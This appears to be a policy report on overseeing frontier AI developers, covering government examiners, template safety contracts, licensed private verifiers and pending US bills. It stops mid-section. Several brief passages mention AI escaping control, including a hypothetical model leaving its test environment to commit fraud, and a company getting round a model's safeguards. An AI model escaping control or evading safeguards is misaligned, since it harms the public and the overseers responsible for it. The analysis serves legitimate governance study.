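# Can a Central Public Body Evaluate Frontier AI Developers and Write Standard Safety Contracts?

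## The proposed division of work and the bodies that exist today

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Few people outside these companies can test such a model or judge its safeguards, and most public offices employ nobody who can. One proposal for overseeing the developers is therefore that a government gather its specialists in a single public body, which would evaluate the developers and write template contracts with safety terms. Government departments, cities and sector regulators would then sign the contracts, monitor whether the developers complied, and act when they did not.

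For many ordinary purchases, such as vehicles or software, a central government office already drafts standard terms that other offices can use without hiring a specialist each time. Applying this method to AI safety is a form of regulation by contract, in which government sets rules for AI through agreements with suppliers instead of through statute. The UK, the US and the EU already have parts of such a system, but these parts belong to different bodies with different kinds of authority.

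### The chain of five tasks

The central body first evaluates the developer by testing its models and examining its safeguards and internal practices, comparing them with a fixed standard or with those of other companies. It then draws on its findings to write contract terms that many public bodies can use. The agency, city or regulator that deals with the developer directly, called the administering body, signs the contract and monitors performance, for instance by reading incident notices and audit logs. If the developer breaks a term, the administering body enforces it by demanding a repair, suspending use of the system, ending the contract or going to court.

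The proposal divides the work after the second task mostly because of cost. A good evaluation of a model is expensive, but it serves every office that uses the model, and a well-drafted clause can be reused in many contracts. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, and no plausible hiring programme would put an AI evaluator in each. A common text also helps buyers bargain, because a developer cannot wear down one small buyer after another over the same clause. Signing, monitoring and enforcement, however, must be repeated for each deployment and depend on local knowledge: what the system does in that office, who relies on it, and whether the office could manage without it at short notice.

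This division separates the power to enforce a contract from the expertise needed to judge a breach. Suppose a city's contract requires a developer to report any weakening of its model's safeguards, and the developer reports one. An official in the city's purchasing department must decide whether the change is a breach. The people who could judge it work for the central body, which has no contract with the developer and so no right to suspend anything. The arrangement works only if the evaluator shares its findings with the signatories and they share incident reports with the evaluator. A central body with a duty to advise on live contracts would therefore be quite different from one that only publishes a template.

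### Testing agreements, purchase contracts and safety undertakings

Public discussion of AI "agreements" runs together three instruments that oblige a developer to do different things.

*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes testing agreements that give a public evaluator access to models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for testing before a model's public release (pre-deployment evaluation) and further assessment afterwards. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. The companies promise access, but NIST describes any resulting changes to their products as voluntary.

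In return, the developer gets a working relationship with the government and expert testing, some of it by officials who know things about weapons and cyber threats that a company cannot easily learn. The developer's main worry is that an unreleased model or a trade secret will leak. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), therefore combines voluntary access with requirements on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property.

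A developer signs a purchase contract with the state because it wants the sale, and the terms can cover much more than price. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing for US federal agencies, issued a contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments of a language model for safety, among other things, and to suspend use at any time. The clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and its requirements extend to subcontractors only if they handle government data. A developer that sells nothing to the government has no obligations under the clause, even if its models are dangerous. The threat of losing a contract also has little influence on a company that earns only a small part of its revenue from that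 contract.

A safety undertaking binds the developer whether or not the state buys anything. The most prominent recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have technical controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures that problems are fixed. The accord covers far more of a developer's conduct than any purchase contract does, including its conduct before it has a product to sell.

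The accord is weak because it creates no new regulatory requirements; Trump described it as morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so each company chooses who will check it. Companies still had reasons to sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord followed an alarming run of AI safety failures and reads it as making self-regulation Washington's official response. By signing, a developer gains some public credit, avoids being the only company to refuse, and perhaps delays a stricter law. The accord leaves room for later legislation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

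The proposed standard safety contracts are meant to apply as broadly as an undertaking and be as enforceable as a purchase contract. The proposal relies on testing agreements to provide the knowledge needed to draft the terms. Combining breadth with enforceability is hard because, in English and American law, a promise given for nothing in return is generally not an enforceable contract. A government that wants binding safety terms from a developer it does not buy from must usually offer something else of value, or legislate.

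### AISI, CAISSI, the EU AI Office and GSA

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park AI safety summit, and took its present name in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation in the heart of government. Its staff test leading models before and after release, inform ministers and allied governments about emerging risks, and carry out and fund research on safeguards. AISI has no statutory power to demand a model, and the UK has no general AI statute that could provide one, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, on plans that the government announced in October 2026, reports that AISI had "once again" gained access to major US models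 before their release, which implies that access can lapse. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power and no obligation on AI developers. AISI therefore performs only the first task, measuring, and needs the developers' consent to do it.

Its American counterpart has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of NIST, the federal standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented that change as a break with "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with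 "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated the next day, uses the current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The latest renaming barely changed the center's duties. The list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the 2025 list nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. It concentrates on what both lists call demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It also builds new tests with private firms. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of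 600 chemistry questions, with both harmless and harmful uses, that Scale AI developed with CAISSI.

CAISSI must represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a duty that fits poorly with being the central author of safety terms. It cannot compel developers to cooperate, and it is not the only body involved in evaluating them. Under the June 2026 executive order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly withholds any authority to create a mandatory licence. CAISSI's place in government is also unsettled. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*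 relays an October 2026 report of a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

The EU AI Office is the only one of the four bodies with a regulator's powers over developers. The European Commission created it in early 2024, within its digital policy department, to carry out the EU's AI Act, particularly its rules on general-purpose models. Acting through the Office, the Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

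The Office also oversaw independent experts as they drafted a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code somewhat resembles a template contract, because many developers can sign the same text, but its legal effect is different. Signatories use it to show that they meet duties the Act imposes on every developer in its scope, including those that refuse to sign. The Office thus measures, monitors and enforces, and it has played a large part in writing terms, but it does all this as a regulator under statute.

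Congress created GSA, by far the oldest of the four bodies, in 1949 to centralise federal purchasing and property management. It has authority over an AI company only as a customer. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's normal purchasing rules that covers a whole category of contracts. Formal rulemaking, with public comment, is to follow. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause goes into new GSA solicitations, contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and GSA will add it by mass modification to the Federal Supply Schedule, the standing set of contracts from which other agencies order. A contractor that learns of a material violation must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours.

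GSA therefore writes terms and signs contracts, and it shares monitoring and enforcement with the agencies that place orders. It also does some measuring through USAi, a platform on which federal staff can try out models before their agency buys them. More than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). Staff can use it to judge whether a tool suits their agency's work, which is a narrower question than whether the company behind the tool can control its most capable models.

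### How much of the chain exists

No country now carries out the whole proposed process. The UK performs the first task, and the EU performs most of them, but under statute. The US has bodies for all five tasks, but the one that examines frontier models does not write the contracts.

| Body | Measure | Write terms | Sign | Monitor | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Yes, with developers' consent | No | Access arrangements only | Tests some models after release | No |
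| CAISSI | Yes, with developers' consent | Voluntary guidelines and standards | Testing agreements only | Tests some models after release | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by legal power | Oversaw a code of practice | No contract needed | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| GSA | Tests tools for agency use | Yes | Yes | Yes, with ordering agencies | Yes, as a buyer |

The arrangement that comes closest to linking evaluation with contracting is a memorandum between the American evaluator, CAISI, and the American purchaser, GSA. It commits CAISI to helping GSA and its partner agencies assess the performance, security and functionality of AI systems in everyday government work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (18 March 2026). In its own announcement, GSA adds that the two will produce guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use themselves.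 This is a small version of the proposed division of work, with one expert body equipping many inexpert ones. But the help consists of methods for choosing and testing tools. Neither announcement gives CAISI a role in drafting contract terms or provides for its findings about a developer to trigger a contractual remedy.

There are four competing views on what to build from these parts. Some people want government to examine developers itself, with its own expert staff. Others want it to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against safety standards. A third group wants it to use its buying power to influence developers through purchasing terms. A fourth wants statute to replace contract, so that safety duties apply to every developer whether or not it signs anything. The central-body proposal combines government examination with contract terms,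 so it faces the difficulties of both. Its prospects depend on five disputed questions: how much a public evaluator can find out about a developer, what a template contract can bind a developer to do, whether bodies without AI expertise can administer a contract they did not write, whether government can recruit and keep the specialists, and who should control the body that employs them.

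## The case for government examining developers itself

The United States already stations federal examiners in its largest banks, its nuclear power plants and the factories that build its weapons. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) draws on all three precedents to argue for resident examiners at the frontier developers. These public employees would test the models, inspect each company's safety practices and report to an authority that can penalise it. Resident examination needs no contract, and it avoids a problem with the central-body proposal, which separates the people who can recognise a breach from those who can act on it.

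### Why the examiners should work for the state

One argument for government examination is that some evaluations require secret information. A private laboratory can test whether a model gives correct instructions for growing a pathogen, but whether those instructions would help a particular hostile group depends on what the group can already do, and often only intelligence agencies know that. OpenAI, which would itself face examination, accepts the point. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, lists classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and secure computing among the capabilities that no private company can replicate. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA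 Resources*.

This advantage belongs to the government as a whole, and an evaluator in the Commerce Department does not automatically share it. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, examines OpenAI's text provision by provision. Khan notes that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form. The government also lacks the developers' methods, their talent and assured access to their models. Khan thinks it could acquire all of these and evaluate models on its own.

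A private auditor that discovers an imminent danger can report it but has no legal authority to stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a licensed verifier would have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) objects that this extra step delays enforcement.

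A public examiner also earns nothing from a favourable verdict. Developers do, as do the auditors they choose and pay, though less directly. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that over two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments, with no external standard to prevent this.

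Supporters think it is practical for government to examine developers itself because there are so few of them. Governments tend to license private assessors when officials cannot handle the volume, which is why FedRAMP, the US programme that clears cloud services for federal use, relies on them. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and argues that, at this scale, government could start work sooner than a private industry, which would first have to be built, and could more easily stay independent.

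### The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation

The most complete design is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 outline for a federal statute. The statute would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Its duties would extend to models that a company uses only in-house, since a model can become dangerous before any customer sees it.

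The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill for compulsory testing by the Energy Department, set its threshold at the same amount of computation. Only Congress could have approved a new definition under that bill, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. ARI would let the regulator adjust the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Until the regulator changed the threshold, the law would not cover a company that built a dangerous model in smaller training runs.

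Each developer must publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how it tests for danger and what it will do about the results. The framework has to address five domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- autonomy, including loss of control

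For every domain, the developer describes its tests and explains why they are sufficient, names the results that would require it to respond, and states when it would notify federal authorities. The regulator may add domains but not remove any.

State laws already require published frameworks but do not guarantee that the frameworks are good enough. ARI would add a binding federal minimum. After the first round of filings, the regulator would set standards and revise them periodically, using developers' published commitments, technical analysis from CAISSI, independent research and the pooled findings of examinations. A revision could relax a technical requirement if the science allows, but could not reduce the margin of safety. If one developer proves that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. Binding standards would stop companies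 from weakening their promises at will, but would also give a developer some reason to keep quiet about an expensive safeguard that might become compulsory.

Examiners check whether the developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). One group of officials tests the models. Another examines the company's practices, working like the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at large banks. Each group can catch problems the other would miss. Testing may reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection may reveal that the company never ran the test. An incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure can also trigger an examination outside the regular schedule.

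Under ARI's proposal, developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own research, and report any material change within four business days. ARI borrowed the format from the reports that listed companies file with the US securities regulator. The filings would include figures an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human reviewed. ARI singles out this subject because AI systems that do much of the research could advance faster than any cycle of standards and examinations. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Congress would also authorise penalties by statute for failing to evaluate or address serious risks, but ARI proposes no amounts.

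The statute would let senior officials in named offices respond to dangers that the standards did not foresee. They could halt development, internal use or release, order specific safeguards, or recall a model. An order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case on a fast timetable, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. The government would have to show substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent.

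Under Anthropic's draft bill, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The model would have to pose a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. ARI's version would protect the public in the days before a hearing, but only by letting officials stop a company for up to three days before they have to ask a judge.

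Five developers, five domains and two kinds of examination make fifty continuous lines of work, even before counting separate models. ARI doubts that government can sustain this volume as the industry grows, so it leaves a later role for accredited private verifiers. At first, officials conduct every examination. Once the regulator certifies that a domain has enough qualified firms, the developer selects one to examine it alongside the government. Later, two firms may carry out the main compliance examinations, one selected by the developer and the other assigned by the government. Officials still conduct a share of the examinations in every domain so that they keep the skill to check the verifiers' work. They never delegate the judgement on adequacy.

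The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until then, states could set stricter rules, and companies that complied with the law could still be sued. Here ARI disagrees with opponents of state regulation. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal AI law will help consumers and industry only if it overrides the differing state rules.

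### Blocking a release or advising against it

OpenAI would also make federal evaluation compulsory for the most capable models before public release, but only once CAISSI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISSI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI also proposes yearly audits by independent firms and periodic technical assessments by organisations that CAISSI certifies. OpenAI has an obvious interest in an evaluator that cannot block its products, but its blueprint would require more than the current voluntary testing.

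Sexton would bar a model from the market if it failed a review. The reviewer would draw on classified information and have to state directly whether the model is safe to release. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Sexton would accept either CAISSI or licensed private verifiers as the reviewer, but considers CAISSI the simpler choice because it is already a government body with a familiar role.

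ARI's plan requires each developer's framework to include the conditions for stopping development or deployment, but it does not require every model to obtain a licence before launch. In ARI's example, if there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, work should halt until the parties resolve it. Read literally, that would let an examiner delay a launch by disputing a safeguard, without going to court, which is a broader power than the emergency order.

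Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced another variant, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators discussed in September letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test products and letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court.

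| Proposal | Timing of review | Power to stop a release | If the government is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Continuous, with scheduled and extra examinations | Yes, under the developer's framework or by emergency order | No general release deadline; an emergency order lapses |
| OpenAI | Before public release | No | The developer may release |
| Sexton, for Third Way | Before release and continuously | Yes | Blocks have time limits; no rule for a late review |
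| American AI Security Act | Before release | Yes, in general, if the developer does not adopt NSA recommendations | The developer may release |

Some of these proposals also use the government's buying power. Earlier in 2026, ARI urged the Trump administration to withhold contracts from companies whose models failed a security review, as the Miami Herald reported. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. Khan considers this one of the more enforceable ideas in OpenAI's blueprint, because government controls its own purchases and needs no new authority. It still depends on someone creating a recognised evaluation.

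### When the evaluator runs out of time

Under OpenAI's blueprint, if CAISSI misses its deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan sees this as the design's main weakness, writing that the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (the blueprint predates the agency's renaming), and so it constrains developers least when the agency is busiest.

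If developers submit twelve models in a period when the evaluator has the staff to finish reviewing eight, the other four are legally released without a completed review. In general, if developers submit *n* models and the evaluator can finish reviewing *c* on time, the share released without a completed review is 1 − *c*/*n* whenever *n* is greater than *c*. Developers largely control *n* because they decide how often to release models. The evaluator can raise *c* by testing each model less thoroughly, but then each completed review provides less evidence about the model.

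Giving the government power to block a release does not solve the problem. The American AI Security Act does this, yet it too permits release when the government fails to finish its examination on time. The shortage already exists. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

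Khan suggests that a late review should lead to a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This would help when the evaluator needs a few more weeks, but it would do little about a permanent shortage of staff, because the extension also runs out. The American AI Security Act, for example, already allows 30 extra days and then permits release.

OpenAI proposes delaying the mandate until the evaluator has the capacity to carry it out. This avoids a law the agency cannot administer, but the mandate would never take effect if Congress never funded that capacity. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that this could leave developers subject to neither state laws nor federal evaluation for a time, because Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the federal evaluation methods may take years.

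The default is also defensible, because without it an agency could block any product indefinitely by doing nothing, and would never have to give a reason that a court could examine. ARI's continuous examinations ease this conflict. A team that has followed a model through training has less to learn in the final month, and the regulator can act before launch day if it finds a problem. But a resident team also needs enough staff, and without a release deadline, outsiders would find it harder to notice a shortage.

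### Delay, error and political control

Developers release frontier models every few months, but regulators can take years to reach a decision. Sexton, who favours mandatory review, points to the Food and Drug Administration, which in June 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. Delay can cost money, and it can also reduce safety if it keeps a model from the people who would use it to repair vulnerable systems. Sexton proposes early access for those defenders, evaluation during development, and decisions that expire or that officials can reverse. ARI's main safeguard is to exempt most of the industry.

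Some critics think even a short compulsory review goes too far. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the September accord between the White House and the developers a positive step in many ways, because it leads towards self-regulation. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This is quicker than any statute, but it lets each developer choose its own examiner, which is the conflict of interest that public examination is meant to remove.

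A second objection is that if one body designs and runs the tests, a danger they miss may reach the public with official clearance. OpenAI rejects a "single institutional gatekeeper" for this reason and wants companies to remain free to bring in other testers. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would have both government and independent experts test models continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. ARI would rotate the examiners, restrict their movement to and from the companies they examine, and investigate when two examinations of the same developer disagree. Comparing examinations would not help in the opening phase, when government is the only examiner, so whistleblowers, state law and the threat of lawsuits would have to do more to guard against mistakes in those years.

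The examiners may also be less independent of developers than they appear, even though the government pays them. OpenAI proposes that CAISSI work with developers to create its measures of AI-driven research, and base them partly on figures that developers supply. Khan accepts that some of this is unavoidable because the companies have most of the expertise, but warns that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Khan wants the government to publish its methods, seek independent validation and make the final decision on the text.

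A recent case supports the fear of political abuse. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, after another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told administration officials. Sexton notes that no systematic evaluation preceded the order, and that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model of similar capability, very differently. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Department of War. The suspension lasted 19 days, according to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

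Opponents say this shows what officials would do with a formal power to block. Proponents reply that officials evidently have the power already, and that a statute would limit it. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues that Congress should replace the present use of old legal authorities, which gives the affected company no due process. To reconcile secrecy with fair notice, De Mooy proposes that the government could publish the capability thresholds that trigger a review while keeping its assessment methods classified, as it has long done with key lengths in export rules for encryption.

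But a new procedure restrains officials only if they have to use it. Anthropic's draft would bar every federal agency other than Commerce from suspending a model. ARI's plan contains no such bar, so a president who disliked the 72-hour limit and the judge could still use export controls instead. Closing this route by law would require either the signature of the president whose discretion it reduced or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, Reuters reported. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November elections Democrats hold at least 259 seats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. That is well short of two-thirds in either chamber, so an override would need Republican votes.

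## The case for licensed private verifiers

Government examination works only if Congress keeps funding the examiners and the president does not interfere with their findings, and the events of 2026 cast doubt on both. Some reformers therefore want the government to license independent private verification organisations, which would examine developers under the supervision of officials.

### Why private bodies might do better

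The usual first argument for private verifiers is that they can offer salaries close to those at the developers, while a federal agency has fixed pay scales and slow recruitment. The fullest case for private verification, Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives this argument little weight. Ball accepts that the public sector may find hiring harder, but notes that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, recruited able specialists.

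Ball worries more about how legislatures fund agencies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces US export controls on AI chips, had bipartisan support but too little money and outdated computer systems. Ball fears Congress would neglect an AI regulator in the same way, and expects private donors to be more generous. Private bodies also tend to adopt new technology sooner, which matters if AI agents come to do much of the testing.

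A single regulator would also be a single target for lobbying. Ball expects professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, to press it for rules that protect their own work, such as requiring a licensed professional to review AI output. They would find it harder to get such rules from competing verifiers with a narrow remit. The verifiers could also try different methods and change them without waiting for a new regulation. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, similarly praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law.

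Each developer would normally hire only one verifier, however, so competition among verifiers would not provide a second opinion. If that verifier's tests missed a danger, another verifier's better test would protect only its own clients until others copied it.

### Ball's exchange of audits for legal protection

Ball wrote the framework as a fellow of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. It builds on *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version companies must choose a private regulator, whereas Ball makes participation voluntary and rewards it. The system would work as follows:

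1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies. Applicants must show technical and legal competence and independence from the AI industry.
2. A developer may seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. Certification shields the developer from tort claims (private lawsuits over injury or loss) when other people cause harm by misusing its models.
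4. The developer loses this shield if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws certification because it has broken the standards.
5. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence. It can revoke the licence of a body that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

If a criminal used a certified model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could not sue the developer, but they could if the model escaped from the company's own test environment and committed the fraud itself. Civil rights and consumer protection law would still apply. Ball also suggests a weaker version, in which the full protection covers only harm below a limit, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless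 the claimant proved otherwise.

Ball defends the liability shield by comparing AI with electricity and telephones. People defrauded over the phone cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks a developer likewise cannot be responsible for every use of general intelligence. But with the shield, victims may lose their claim against the only party able to pay.

Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer has a financial reason to join only if the liability it avoids is worth more than the cost of meeting the standards. Courts have not settled how far developers are liable for misuse, so nobody can estimate that benefit precisely. A company that expected few successful lawsuits could stay out even if its models were very dangerous.

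Ball also anticipates that developers might choose the most lenient verifier. If the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong, so each developer has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. But if three of the five leading developers used the same verifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might hesitate to revoke it.

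### What the 2026 bills would require

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed licensed verification in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the draft would have put CAISI (now CAISSI) in charge of licensing the verifiers. Frontier companies would have had to hire a licensed verifier but would not have had to follow its recommendations.

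The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put verification in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill gives the licensing power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires the largest developers to participate and gives them no liability shield in return.

A frontier developer counts as "large" if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough.

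A model passes the test for "good enough" if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. In simplified form, *B* must be greater than *p* × *H*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would cause. Under a literal reading, a model with $200 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion. The verifier would also have to estimate the benefits, which takes economic forecasting, a quite different skill from testing models.

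An assessment would impose these duties on a very large developer:

- It must give the verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only in-house.
- The verifier reports at least every six months, sending its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the company cannot soften the official copy first.
- Within 14 days, the developer must explain in writing how it will carry out the recommended repairs. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is adequate.
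- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary its response and the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

A developer that breaches these duties would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill sets no specific penalty for failing to make a recommended repair, although later regulations could make some repairs compulsory. Sexton objects that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before launch, whether a model should reach the public. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 unless renewed. Even Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have tools to close safety gaps earlier.

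The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force, but the full text had not appeared ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

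If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It may then compete with a bill from Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that he is drafting legislation on testing, auditing and disclosure. Congress could still make audits compulsory even if this bill fails. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party audits.

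### The Gujarat audit experiment

Developers would pay their own verifiers, and Sexton warns that this could make the verifiers "rubber stamps" if Congress designs the system badly. Some of the best evidence on this danger comes from factory pollution in India.

The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial, conducted with the regulator, covering 473 plants. The trial randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

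The new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference.

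Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

### What carries over to a few AI developers

The trial is strong evidence that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can corrupt the audits, and that changing those terms can largely fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act makes only some of these changes.

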